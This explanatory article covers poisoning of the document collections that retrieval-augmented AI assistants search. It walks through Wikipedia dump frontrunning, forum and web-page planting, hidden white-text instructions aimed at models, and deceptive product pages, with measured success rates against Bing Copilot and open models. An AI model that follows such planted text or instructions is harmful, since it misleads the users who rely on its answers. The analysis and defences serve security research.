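# How attackers get text into the document collections that AI assistants search

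## How text enters a retrieval corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and gives them to a language model along with the question so that the model can write an answer. Developers use RAG because a language model's training data stops at some date and leaves out private documents. People who write documents in the corpus have some influence over the answers, so someone who gets text into it can change what an assistant tells other people without altering the model. Researchers call these attacks corpus poisoning or knowledge corruption.

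Research on such attacks has grown quickly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works that appeared up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that start by putting malicious content into the corpus, while only four of the 56 that mainly present defences describe ones that act at that point. Attack papers generally assume that attackers can put text into the corpus, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

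### A help assistant, step by step

A hypothetical company sells thermostats and runs a help assistant for its customers and staff. A customer asks the assistant how long they have to return a faulty thermostat.

Before the question arrived, software collected the company's documents, including manuals, help pages, the returns policy and old support tickets. It cut them into passages of perhaps a paragraph each, a step called chunking, because a language model accepts a limited amount of text and a whole manual is a poor match for any single question. A second model then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar matters got similar numbers. For example, "refund window" and "time allowed for returns" share no words, but their vectors are close together. The software then stored the vectors and passages in an index. This whole process is called ingestion.

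When the question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text $T$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that produce the vectors and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between them. The $k$ texts with the highest scores go forward; Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 by default. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that weighs the question against each candidate passage in finer detail and reorders them. In the pipeline that Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, built to resemble deployed systems, the retriever hands ten candidates to the reranker and the top five of the reordered list go to the language model.

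The model answers the customer from about five passages out of what may be many thousands. The size of the collection gives less protection against a stray false sentence than it seems to, because a passage competes only with others on the same subject, and a small company may have only three about returns.

### Stored indexes, connected files and live search

Some assistants do not keep their corpus in a single index of their own. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge base that mixes public sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, with private ones, such as a hospital's patient records. Where text is stored affects how an outsider can add to it and how long the additions last.

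The simplest case is the stored index just described, which somebody fills and refreshes from time to time. Between refreshes, the index holds a snapshot of the source, and the assistant keeps using it even if the original changes or disappears.

In many workplaces, the assistant reads the company's files and mail through connectors, software that gives it access to other services. Microsoft offers two types for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. Synced connectors copy content from an outside service, such as Google Drive or the wiki product Confluence, into Microsoft's index on a recurring schedule. Federated connectors search the outside service when the user asks a question and index nothing. If someone deletes malicious text from the outside service, a federated connector will not find it at the next question, but a synced copy may stay searchable until the next sync.

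With live search, the assistant queries a web search engine and reads the results instead of searching the company's collection. Anyone can publish a web page, but even a relevant page may not appear in the results.

### Write access

Write access is the ability to add or change text that the system may later fetch, with or without an account on the system itself. Microsoft lists a user's mailbox among the content that Copilot's index covers, so even a stranger who emails an employee adds text to the corpus that the employee's assistant searches. If the thermostat company feeds old support tickets to its assistant, its customers also add text to the corpus whenever they file a ticket.

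Zou and colleagues describe attackers who maliciously edit Wikipedia pages, post fake news, run malicious websites, or work inside a company with a private knowledge base. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) gives the usual assumption in general terms, that an attacker can write to part of the knowledge source but cannot control users' questions and can see little or nothing of the retriever and the model.

Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is fair. Zhang and colleagues call it often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores, while *Confundo* (2026) argues that many deployments build their databases from weakly curated sources. These positions are partly compatible, because a store can be carefully curated in one part and open in another. Suppose the thermostat company starts with forty policy documents that two managers approve, then connects its ticket archive. The approval rule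 for the policies stays the same, but any customer who files a ticket can now add text to the store.

The controls on connectors don't close this gap. Microsoft requires an AI administrator to deploy a connector, and its prebuilt synced connectors also need administrator access to the outside service. These rules limit who can attach a source, but the source's own permissions still determine who can write in it.

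### Five events in a row

Planted text is text that an attacker has placed so that an assistant will fetch and use it. Suppose the thermostat company also copies its public customer forum into the index once a week, and somebody posts there that faulty units must be returned within seven days, when the real limit is sixty days. Five things have to happen for that post to mislead a customer.

1. The source accepts it. The forum software, and any moderator who approves posts, lets it through.
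2. It survives until collection. Nobody deletes or corrects it before the weekly copy.
3. It passes ingestion. Any filters leave it in, and the sentence that matters comes through the cutting in one usable piece.
4. The system retrieves it. For some customer's question, the passage ranks high enough to reach the model.
5. The model uses it. The answer repeats the seven-day limit and not the sixty-day one.

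Write these events as $A$, $S$, $I$, $R$ and $U$. Each can happen only if the earlier ones did, so the overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P = P(A)\cdot P(S\mid A)\cdot P(I\mid A,S)\cdot P(R\mid A,S,I)\cdot P(U\mid A,S,I,R).$$

The numbers in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic. They describe a forum with fast moderators.

| Event | Chance, given the earlier events (invented) | Running product |
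|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Survives until collected | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Passes ingestion | 0.90 | 0.081 |
| Retrieved | 0.80 | 0.065 |
| Used in the answer | 0.70 | 0.045 |

Four of the five probabilities are at least 70%, but the result is under 5% because the chance of survival is only 10%. Even if the attacker raised the other four to 100%, the total would reach only 10%, since a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. Raising survival alone from 10% to 50% would bring the total to about 23%. A sensible attacker would therefore work on survival, perhaps by posting an hour before the copy is made. A test that begins with the text already in the index leaves out this factor, which limits the result most.

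The product, about 4.5% on the invented figures, is the chance that one post misleads one customer who asks about returns. Results for different customers are not independent, because acceptance, survival and ingestion happen once per post, while retrieval and use happen each time a customer asks. On these figures, the post has about an 8% chance of being indexed, and while it stays in the index it misleads 56% of the customers who ask about returns. Most such posts therefore mislead no one, but the few that are indexed can mislead many customers. The attacker can also try again. Twenty independent attempts at 4.5% would give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a moderator who has deleted one such post will be looking for the next.

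Live search and federated connectors don't use a separate collection. To survive, the text must still be at its source when a user asks a question, and the only ingestion step is whatever trimming the system does before passing the page to the model.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain, mostly towards its end. Zhang and colleagues tested Co-STORM, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes a report, by adding a short promotional text to one frequently returned page per topic. The agent received the altered text in 60.6% of runs (the exposure rate), and its report named the promoted item in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs. No report mentioned the item without exposure, so the exposure rate limited the mention rate. For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues used software to insert the text into the search results before they reached the agent, and posted nothing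 on the live web. This made acceptance and survival in effect certain, so the 30.7% is the product of the probabilities of the remaining links.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well planted documents still matched their target questions after being cut into passages. They divided the score of the best passage by the score of the whole document. At the smallest passage size they tried, 128, the median ratio for three earlier attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34, and all the documents fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a passage. The result is odd for one of the three, PoisonedRAG, because Zou and colleagues, who designed it, aimed for texts of about thirty words plus the question. Texts that short should fit in one passage if the sizes count tokens (words or fragments of words), as they usually do. The loss probably applies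 to longer documents than the ones Zou and colleagues planted. Attackers who plan for the cutting can avoid this loss. When Nie and colleagues wrote planted text so that each piece made sense by itself, the median ratio at the same size was 0.81 and only 7% of documents fell below the threshold.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

The standard definitions of the last two events come from Zou and colleagues. The retrieval condition is that the planted text $P$ is among the top $k$ texts the system fetches for the target question $Q$, which requires its vector to be close to the question's. The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer $R$ when $P$ alone is its context for $Q$. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that meets this condition will probably also produce $R$ when it appears among other passages, but the definition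 doesn't require this. In the thermostat case, the system may retrieve the real policy along with the forum post.

An attacker's text must be retrieved and must also lead the assistant to give the attacker's answer, and making the text easier to retrieve can make it worse at producing that answer. The text closest to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the questions, the system retrieved them every time but gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Arzanipour and colleagues count poisoning as successful once the retriever returns any planted document, so their definition would score those copies as a complete success.

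Yin and colleagues found a similar flaw in tests of attacks that try to push a product to the top of an assistant's recommendations. In earlier evaluations, the altered product description went straight into the model's context. Yin and colleagues instead put it back into the corpus, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline, using product data from Amazon. Descriptions that had ranked tenth before the alteration still made the top ten 79.9% of the time on average. For the attack that appended a fixed block of commands, the rate was only 59.3%, because the extra words diluted the description's match to the shopper's query. Attacks that used the model's internal parameters to search for effective token strings had overall success rates below 2%.

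However, later stages sometimes help the attacker. With retrieval held fixed, adding the reranker raised attack success by 16.5% on average, because it wrongly moved some of the planted text up the list. This is one reason to estimate each probability for the particular system instead of assuming that every extra stage makes it safer.

Planted text may be a false claim, such as the seven-day limit, or an instruction to the assistant, such as to send customers to a particular repair firm. Both can arrive by the same route, because the system collects, splits and fetches them in the same way.

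### The questions to put to every route

A route is the series of steps by which a person's text reaches the corpus. Routes differ mainly in their early steps, which laboratory tests tend to assume always succeed. Six questions help identify these differences.

- Who may write? The answer can be anyone at all, anyone with a free account, any customer, or any employee.
- What check does the text meet? A moderator, a spam filter and an approval step each stop different things, and some text gets past a human reader altogether. *Needle-in-RAG* mentions attacks that hide text through quirks of parsing and display, so that it survives ingestion although nobody looking at the document would notice it.
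- How long until it is searchable? Microsoft gives near real time for documents in a user's mailbox and daily indexing for new files on SharePoint sites (its shared document sites) that two or more people can open. A short delay leaves little time for anyone to catch the text first.
- How long does it stay? This depends on how quickly people correct the source, and then on how long any copy outlives the correction.
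- Whose questions does it reach? Copilot returns only content that the person asking already has permission to read, so text in one employee's mailbox affects that employee's answers, while a file on a site open to the whole company can affect everybody's.
- Can anyone trace the writer? Provenance, a record of where a document came from and who wrote or approved it, is among the least studied parts of the subject. Two of the four corpus-level defences that Xu and colleagues found deal with it, and the other two work backwards from a bad answer to the passages responsible. That identifies the passage; the name of the person behind it has to come from the source's own records, if it kept any.

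## Editing a public wiki just before it is copied

Almost anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article, so an attacker can easily add a false sentence. Volunteers and software watch new edits and undo the bad ones, often within minutes. But many systems read a snapshot of Wikipedia instead of the live site. If the snapshot is taken just before the false sentence is removed, it will still contain that sentence after the article has been corrected.

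Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call a deliberate attempt to hit that moment frontrunning. Hundreds of earlier papers had taken it for granted that an attacker could alter a dataset, and Carlini and colleagues asked how. They studied the datasets on which developers train models, and used Wikipedia as their test case for frontrunning. (Their other attack, split-view poisoning, works through lapsed web addresses.)

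An attacker who ignores timing will very rarely get an edit into a snapshot. In 2022, English Wikipedia produced two snapshots a month, and by the paper's estimate editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. An edit made at a random time and caught after 2.5 hours has about a 0.7% chance of being live when a snapshot reaches its article.

### Predicting when an article will be copied

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers complete copies, called dumps, for download. In 2022 the English dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran side by side, each reading its own block of articles in order of ID number. Two articles in the same dump could therefore be copied many hours apart, so an attacker who knew only the date could easily edit one article too late and another much too early.

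The timing of each article was still predictable. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published live statistics showing when each dump began. The order never changed, and the programs worked at almost the same speed from one dump to the next. If the last dump reached an article nine hours after it started, the next one would reach it after about nine hours too. In symbols, the predicted copying time of article $i$ is

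$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (\hat t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ and $t_{0,\mathrm{prev}}$ are the published start times of the current and previous dumps, and $\hat t_{i,\mathrm{prev}}$ is an estimate of when the previous dump read the article.

The dumps did not record when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from the exact edit times that Wikipedia publishes. An edit that appears in the dump must have been made before the article was copied, and a missing edit must have been made after. For a single article those two edits may be days apart, which is too wide a gap to be useful. The researchers narrowed it by using the fixed order in which articles are copied. If the dump includes an edit made at 08:50 to an article earlier in the block, the program must have reached the later article after 08:50. A missing edit to an article further down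 the block sets an upper limit in the same way. They then fitted a straight line through the narrowed intervals. The estimates were at most 27 minutes off on average, and most predictions for the following dump came within roughly 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed. Dumps also sped up slightly over the months, so the real copying tended to happen a little before the predicted time.

### Too early or too late

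An attacker with a predicted time can fail in two ways. If the edit comes too late, the program has already read the article. If it comes too early, somebody reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues put both into one expression for the fraction of malicious edits that reach the dump:

$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\Bigl(1-p_{\mathrm{rev}}\bigl(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\mathrm{high}}\bigr)\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(1-\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\mathrm{low}}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

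Here $D$ is the set of articles and $a$ is the shift, the amount of time between every edit and the article's predicted copying time. A negative shift means editing earlier. The first factor is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before the copying. The second is 1 if the edit precedes the copying and 0 otherwise. The true copying time is known only to lie between $t_i^{\mathrm{low}}$ and $t_i^{\mathrm{high}}$, so each factor uses the end that is worse for the attacker. The edit must precede the earliest possible time and survive until the latest.

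Suppose the predicted time for an article is 09:10 and the true time is between 08:50 and 09:20. An edit at 09:10 counts as a failure because the program may already have copied the article. Editing at 08:40 counts as in time, but the edit has to last 40 minutes, until 09:20.

Whether 40 minutes gives editors enough time to undo a malicious edit depends on how fast they work. Carlini and colleagues measured this using every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by searching edit comments for words that editors use when they undo something, assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

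| Time since the edit | Share of reverts still to come |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of the malicious edits that editors eventually catch are caught within five minutes, and few are caught after half an hour. An edit made an hour before the page is copied is therefore only about three percentage points less likely to survive than one made half an hour before. Since an edit made even a minute after the page is copied won't be included, the attacker does better to leave some extra time.

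Carlini and colleagues tried a range of shifts and estimated that the best one would let an attacker get altered text into the dump for 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles ($\mathcal{A}(a)=0.065$), roughly ten times what random timing would achieve.

This maximum is hard to reconcile with the revert times in the table. If one revert in ten takes more than a day, an attacker who edited every article a full day ahead would get about 10% of the edits into the dump by predicting only the date. Carlini and colleagues also make a rougher estimate, in which the attacker edits within an hour of the copying and the 32% of edits that last longer than that get through. They do not explain why the stricter calculation gives a result so far below both figures. That result is a lower bound, so the true value can be higher. A cautious reader might take 6.5% as the floor and a third as a generous ceiling.

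Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% from public logs. They made no edits themselves, because they thought it unethical to vandalise an encyclopaedia for a measurement, and no one has observed the attack succeeding at that rate. The figure may be too high because it ignores limits on how fast one person may edit and the bans that editors would impose on anyone altering thousands of pages. It also uses the best shift in hindsight, though a patient attacker could estimate that from older dumps. The figure may be too low because it allows only one attempt per article, understates how long vandalism lasts when the bad text came from an edit before the last one, and leaves out bad edits that nobody has reverted.

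### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were higher than the estimate for English.

A smaller edition takes less time to copy, so the time at which each article is copied varies less. It also changes less between dumps, so the programs run at a steadier speed. The low end of the range partly reflects the method. Where edits are rare, the interval around each copying time is wide, and the formula gives a small number because it always assumes the worst end of that interval. Carlini and colleagues attribute the very low bounds on some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, to this effect. Their results for small wikis are therefore weak evidence of safety, and an assistant that answers in a language with few Wikipedia editors may be easier to attack this way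 than an English one.

### When an assistant searches the copy

False text in a snapshot used for training is close to permanent, because developers keep using old dumps and correcting the article does not change a model already trained on it. In RAG, the false text sits in an index, and the next refresh can remove it. Suppose a school's homework assistant searches an index built from the 1 March dump, and someone changed a date in one article an hour before the copy was made. An editor corrects the article by lunchtime, but the assistant keeps giving the wrong date until the school loads the April dump, or for as long as the assistant is in use if the school never refreshes the index.

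The 6.5% also means something different for an attack on an assistant than for an attack on a training set. Someone poisoning a training set wants to alter a share of the data, and Carlini and colleagues cite work in which 0.01% was enough, so 6.5% of the articles would be far more than needed. Someone targeting an assistant needs only the article the system will fetch for the target question, and the average over millions of pages may be a poor guide to the chance of success on that article. Articles that answer common questions probably have the most people watching them. An attacker can choose a neglected page, where text lasts longer, but fewer people will ask about its subject.

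Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds, as they do on a forum. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of reaching a dump, twelve in a year would give about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded.

Edits are easier to trace on Wikipedia than in most sources. It records the time and account for each one, so anyone who follows a wrong answer back to its passage can usually find which account wrote the passage and how long it stayed up.

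### Shuffling the order and holding the copy back

Both defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed against frontrunning force the attacker to keep the false text in place for longer than editors need to remove it.

In the first, Wikimedia would read the articles in random order. An attacker could no longer tell when an article's turn would come and would have to keep the text up for the whole run. With an average detection time of $\Delta = 2.5$ hours and a run of 24 hours, the protected share is

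$$1-\frac{\Delta}{t_n-t_0}=1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.896,$$

where $t_n-t_0$ is the length of the run. Carlini and colleagues give it as 89.5%. An edit that stands for 2.5 hours overlaps a randomly chosen copying time in about one case in ten.

Shuffling would add almost no time, because the English dump already took nearly a day. But one edit in ten lasts longer than a day, and shuffling would not keep those edits out of the dump. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the text after each revert. The tenth of edits that still get through is more than the 6.5% the attack achieves with no defence, but the first figure is based on an average and the second on worst-case assumptions, so the rougher 32% is a fairer comparison.

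The second defence is a delay. Wikimedia would copy the articles, hold the copy for a set period, apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time, and then release it. Only trusted editors' changes would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text. Based on measured revert times, lengthening the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the copy. A day's delay seems a minor drawback for a file that people download once or twice a month.

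Neither defence protects much against edits to pages that few people watch, or against changes that a human reader would accept as correct. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Wikipedia's copies in 2026

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the system that makes the dumps, but for other reasons. Its engineers wanted simpler code and more reliable exports, according to *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, a ticket in Wikimedia's public tracker, Phabricator.

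In January 2026 Wikimedia began publishing the new exports beside the old dumps and dropped the mid-month run, so both now appear once a month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the decision and marks the old text dumps as deprecated. The download page, Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, directs people to the new exports. But an engineer told a user that there was no plan to stop producing the old file of article text, which several volunteers' tools depend on, so the two systems will probably run side by side for some time.

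The old file seems about as predictable as before. It still comes out on a public schedule, and the announced changes do not include a random order or a waiting period.

The new exports start on the 1st of the month and read from a table in Wikimedia's internal data store instead of from the wiki itself. The table holds the current version of every page and is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An edit therefore gets into the export if it is live when the table last takes in that page's changes before the export. A companion table holds every past version. In a check of one day in August 2025, 99.6% of changes reached that table within 24 hours, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*.

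If the export reads one fixed state of the table, the order of the articles no longer matters, and the 2022 method of tracking each program through its block would be useless. This does not make the new system safer, because all the articles would share one cut-off, and an attacker would need to estimate one time each month instead of millions. No one has measured whether an outsider could estimate that time to within half an hour, as in 2022. The daily update also does not replace the one-day hold. It keeps out edits that editors have already reverted, but it includes an edit made shortly before it runs, and no later check removes that edit from the month's file.

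Dropping the mid-month run lets a false sentence remain in the newest dump for up to 31 days instead of 19, but it halves the number of attempts an attacker can make. An attacker who tries before every dump, with the same chance of success each time, would on average keep the text in the newest dump for the same share of the year under either schedule.

Organisations that want fresher text can use Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers bulk snapshots on a schedule the customer sets, the latest version of any single article on request, and a live stream of every change. A free account includes one fresh snapshot a month and up to 50,000 single-article requests. Wikimedia Enterprise also publishes machine-learning datasets on outside sites, such as a beta dataset of English and French articles on Kaggle, last updated in May 2026. These sources differ considerably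 in how they handle an edit that editors revert after ten minutes.

| Source | When it picks up an article | How long the reverted text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly dump or export | Once a month, on a public schedule | Until the user loads the next one |
| Enterprise snapshot | When the customer chooses | Until the customer's next snapshot |
| Single-article request | At the moment of the request | Gone at the next request, unless the customer stores the text |
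| Live stream | At every change | About ten minutes, if the customer applies the revert |
| Ready-made dataset | When Wikimedia Enterprise publishes it | Until a new edition appears and the user downloads it |

Frontrunning depends on knowing when a snapshot will be taken, and an outsider cannot look up a customer's private schedule. With the live stream, an attacker does not need to time the edit, because every edit reaches the customer. If the customer's software applies corrections promptly, though, the text lasts only as long as it does on Wikipedia. A system that adds new text at once but processes corrections in a weekly batch would be less safe than a monthly dump that happened to miss the edit.

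Even if Wikimedia doesn't adopt a hold, operators of assistants can leave new edits out of their own index until they are a day old, or look up the current version of the articles that matter most to them before indexing a dump. With 50,000 free requests a month, an operator couldn't recheck all of the several million articles in English Wikipedia, but a company whose assistant answers questions about medicines or tax could recheck the pages on those subjects.

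### Screening, and a hoax that needed no timing

The revert times from 2021 and 2022 already reflect the use of automated tools. On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG has undone obvious vandalism for more than a decade, often within seconds, and edit filters block some changes before they are saved. Since 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation has also offered smaller editions a tool called Automoderator, which reverts edits that a machine-learning model rates as very likely to be bad. Editions that use it may now catch vandalism faster than Carlini and colleagues' figures suggest. German Wikipedia shows readers a newcomer's edit only after an experienced editor has checked it, but an export that takes the newest version of each page may still include unchecked edits.

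All of these tools work best on text that looks wrong, so they are less likely to catch a changed digit in a plausible sentence whose source few people can check. Starting around 2012, a Chinese Wikipedia user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on medieval Russian history, many of them largely invented, including accounts of wars and of a great silver mine at Kashin. The articles were long and detailed and cited real publications, mostly in languages that few Chinese editors could read. Zhemao claimed scholarly credentials and used extra accounts to make the work look well supported. In June 2022 Yifan, a Chinese novelist reading about the mine for a book, tried to follow the references and found that they did not support the story. Editors then began deleting the articles.

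Zhemao appears to have had no interest in datasets or assistants and made no effort to time the edits. Every snapshot of Chinese Wikipedia made in those ten years would still have included the false articles that existed at the time. A frontrunning edit is hard to keep in place for even an hour, but these articles were almost certain to survive until the next snapshot. Copying articles in random order would have made no difference. Neither would holding edits for a day, because no trusted editor had a correction to apply. The hoax took years of writing and a reputation built up under a false identity, which is far more than an attacker needs for one well-timed edit.

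The hoax lasted partly because its subject was obscure, which would also have limited how many people asked about it. But an assistant that did get such a question would have found few competing passages, because the invented article may in some cases have been the only one on its subject. Carlini and colleagues left out the Chinese edition, among others, because they could not get its snapshots for the period they studied. Their measurements would not have revealed the hoax anyway, since a false article that nobody has reverted does not appear in data on revert times. An index built from a May 2022 snapshot would still contain the article about the silver mine unless its owner has rebuilt it.

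## Getting an attacker's own web page into an assistant's search results

An attacker who publishes on their own website has no editors to get past. They decide when the page goes up and when it comes down, so acceptance and survival, the hard parts of the Wikipedia attack, are close to certain. The hard part is now retrieval, because search engines index billions of pages and an assistant that uses live search reads only a handful before it answers.

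### From publication to answer

Suppose error code 47 on a thermostat means a flat battery. A repair firm that wants more call-outs publishes a page saying the code means dangerous wiring and the owner should book a technician.

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download the pages they reach. The engine then decides whether to index each page, which means storing its text so that searches can match it. When somebody searches, the engine picks out matching pages and ranks them. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two rounds as in a stored index, a quick match and then a slower reordering.

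Some assistants use an established search engine, and others run their own crawlers. The assistant usually turns the user's question into search queries that the user never sees, and gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts from each page). It may answer from the snippets alone or fetch some of the pages in full. If it reads only the snippets, a false sentence elsewhere on an attacker's page does not reach it.

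| Step | Competition with other pages | Where the engine's spam controls act |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled | Little, though a new site with few links may wait | The engine can skip sites it already treats as spam |
| Indexed | Little, except against near-copies | The engine can leave the page out |
| Ranked | Against every indexed page on the subject | The engine can push the page or the whole site down |
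| Returned as a snippet or fetched in full | For a few places | Only the assistant's own filters remain |
| Used and cited | Against the other pages the model reads | Only the assistant's own filters remain |

These steps can take less than a day. *How AI Highlighted the 1 Bad Review We Got in 24 Years*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, describes a post the agency published to correct assistants' answers about its staff turnover. Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited the post the same day, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) did not cite it at first. By February the citations had almost disappeared, and they came back after the agency republished the post. This is one company's account of its own marketing, but it suggests that a page can drop out of the results while it is still online.

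### Ordinary marketing and deception

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a page, or the links that lead to it, so that search engines rank it higher. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that AI assistants mention it, cite it or recommend what it promotes. Companies such as Profound and AirOps sell GEO as a service. They repeatedly question several assistants, record which pages the answers cite, and write new material based on the results.

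Wen, Zhang and colleagues divide GEO text into two parts, which correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions that Zou and colleagues set for planted text. One part, the booster, gets the page retrieved, and the other, the shifter, changes what the assistant writes once it has the page. A good booster $b$ for a topic $t$ has a high average similarity to the questions people might ask:

$$J(b) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Pi(t)}[\mathrm{Sim}(q,b)],$$

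where $\Pi(t)$ is the range of questions on the topic. The repair firm would want its page to match "thermostat error 47", "what does E47 mean" and "heating off, code 47" equally well.

Rewording a question can greatly change which websites an assistant cites. Wen, Zhang and colleagues put 30 questions on subjects such as travel, health and finance to OpenAI and Gemini models, then asked each question again with about 13% of the words changed. They compared the websites cited in the two answers using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For Gemini-3-flash, the citations changed for every question, with an average distance of 0.87. They changed for 83% of questions for GPT-5.4, but only 13% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers do not report asking any question twice in the same words, so some of the change may be the ordinary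 randomness of live systems. Still, an attacker who tunes a page to one phrasing of a question can't count on the assistant finding it when the question is worded differently.

Much of the work people do to make their pages visible to assistants is harmless. A company that states its returns policy clearly, with the date and a source, makes the assistant's answer better. Wen, Zhang and colleagues use truthfulness to separate legitimate operators from deceptive ones, who seek the same visibility but are willing to use invented statistics, fake endorsements and instructions aimed at the model. Pages that are merely self-serving fall in between. In an interview with Scientific American, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalled a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first.

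Google's spam rules deal mainly with how a page got its ranking. They forbid tricks such as stuffing a page with keywords or building networks of sites that link to one another. A single well-written page with a false claim about error code 47 might break none of these rules. To catch it, a search engine would have to check the claim against the code's actual meaning.

### Preference manipulation in 2024

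Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), at ETH Zurich, ran the first well-known test of this on commercial assistants. Their paper, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, uses the term "preference manipulation" for text that makes a model favour the writer's product over competing ones. They put 50 pages on their own domain, advertising cameras, books and news services that did not exist. Some pages also contained instructions to the model. Such instructions can be hidden from human readers in tiny white type.

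They then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, to recommend a camera from a list that mixed their fictitious cameras with real models from brands such as Nikon. Without the instructions, Copilot recommended the fake camera 34.0% of the time and the real ones 57.9%. With the instructions, it recommended the fake camera 59.4% of the time, while the rate for the real ones stayed at 57.9%. When both cameras were fictitious and neither page carried instructions, Copilot always recommended both. When one page carried instructions, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the attacker's camera as the other.

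An attacker can also put the instructions promoting a product on a page other than the product's own. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when a page promoted itself. In 80% of the successes, though, the answer didn't mention the page containing the instructions. The attack worked best when the model read that page last, so the top of the search results is not always the best place for an attack.

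Nestaas and colleagues also varied how many of four competing pages contained an attack, on Bing and Perplexity. A seller who was not attacking gained by starting, whatever the others did, but when several attacked, all of them lost. Perplexity, then running the model Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had defected. In an invented example with two camera sellers, each gets 50 recommendations in every hundred answers if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. If both attack, the assistant gives up on many questions and each gets 30. Attacking is better whether the rival stays honest (80 instead of 50) or attacks too (30 instead of 10), so both attack, even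 if they would prefer an honest market, and each gets 30 instead of 50.

Nestaas and colleagues reported the weakness to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections. The percentages describe products of that time.

### Tests from 2026

Later work has concentrated on pages that contain no instructions. For *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 600 shopping cases in six categories, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. Each case had about twenty candidate products, along with product pages and reviews that ChatGPT's shopping tool had found on the web. The researchers chose three products at random in each case and used GPT-5.5 to rewrite one source for one product at a time, in 22 ways. All other sources stayed truthful. As a control, they also had the same source rewritten honestly.

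The table gives the share of runs in which the chosen product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight rewrites that most resembled real seller pages. The last column is for runs with an added instruction to check, product by product, whether the sources support each claim.

| Model | Honest rewrite | Deceptive rewrite | Deceptive rewrite, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
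| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The largest single rise was 83.2 percentage points, from 12.7% to 95.9%. These models are fairly small and anyone can download them, but the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash also rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. With Gemma, a one-sided comparison note got the product into the top three more often (84.0%) than text addressed to AI assistants (76.3%). That explains why telling the models to ignore instructions in the sources barely changed the rate, by between −2.2 and +3.0 points.

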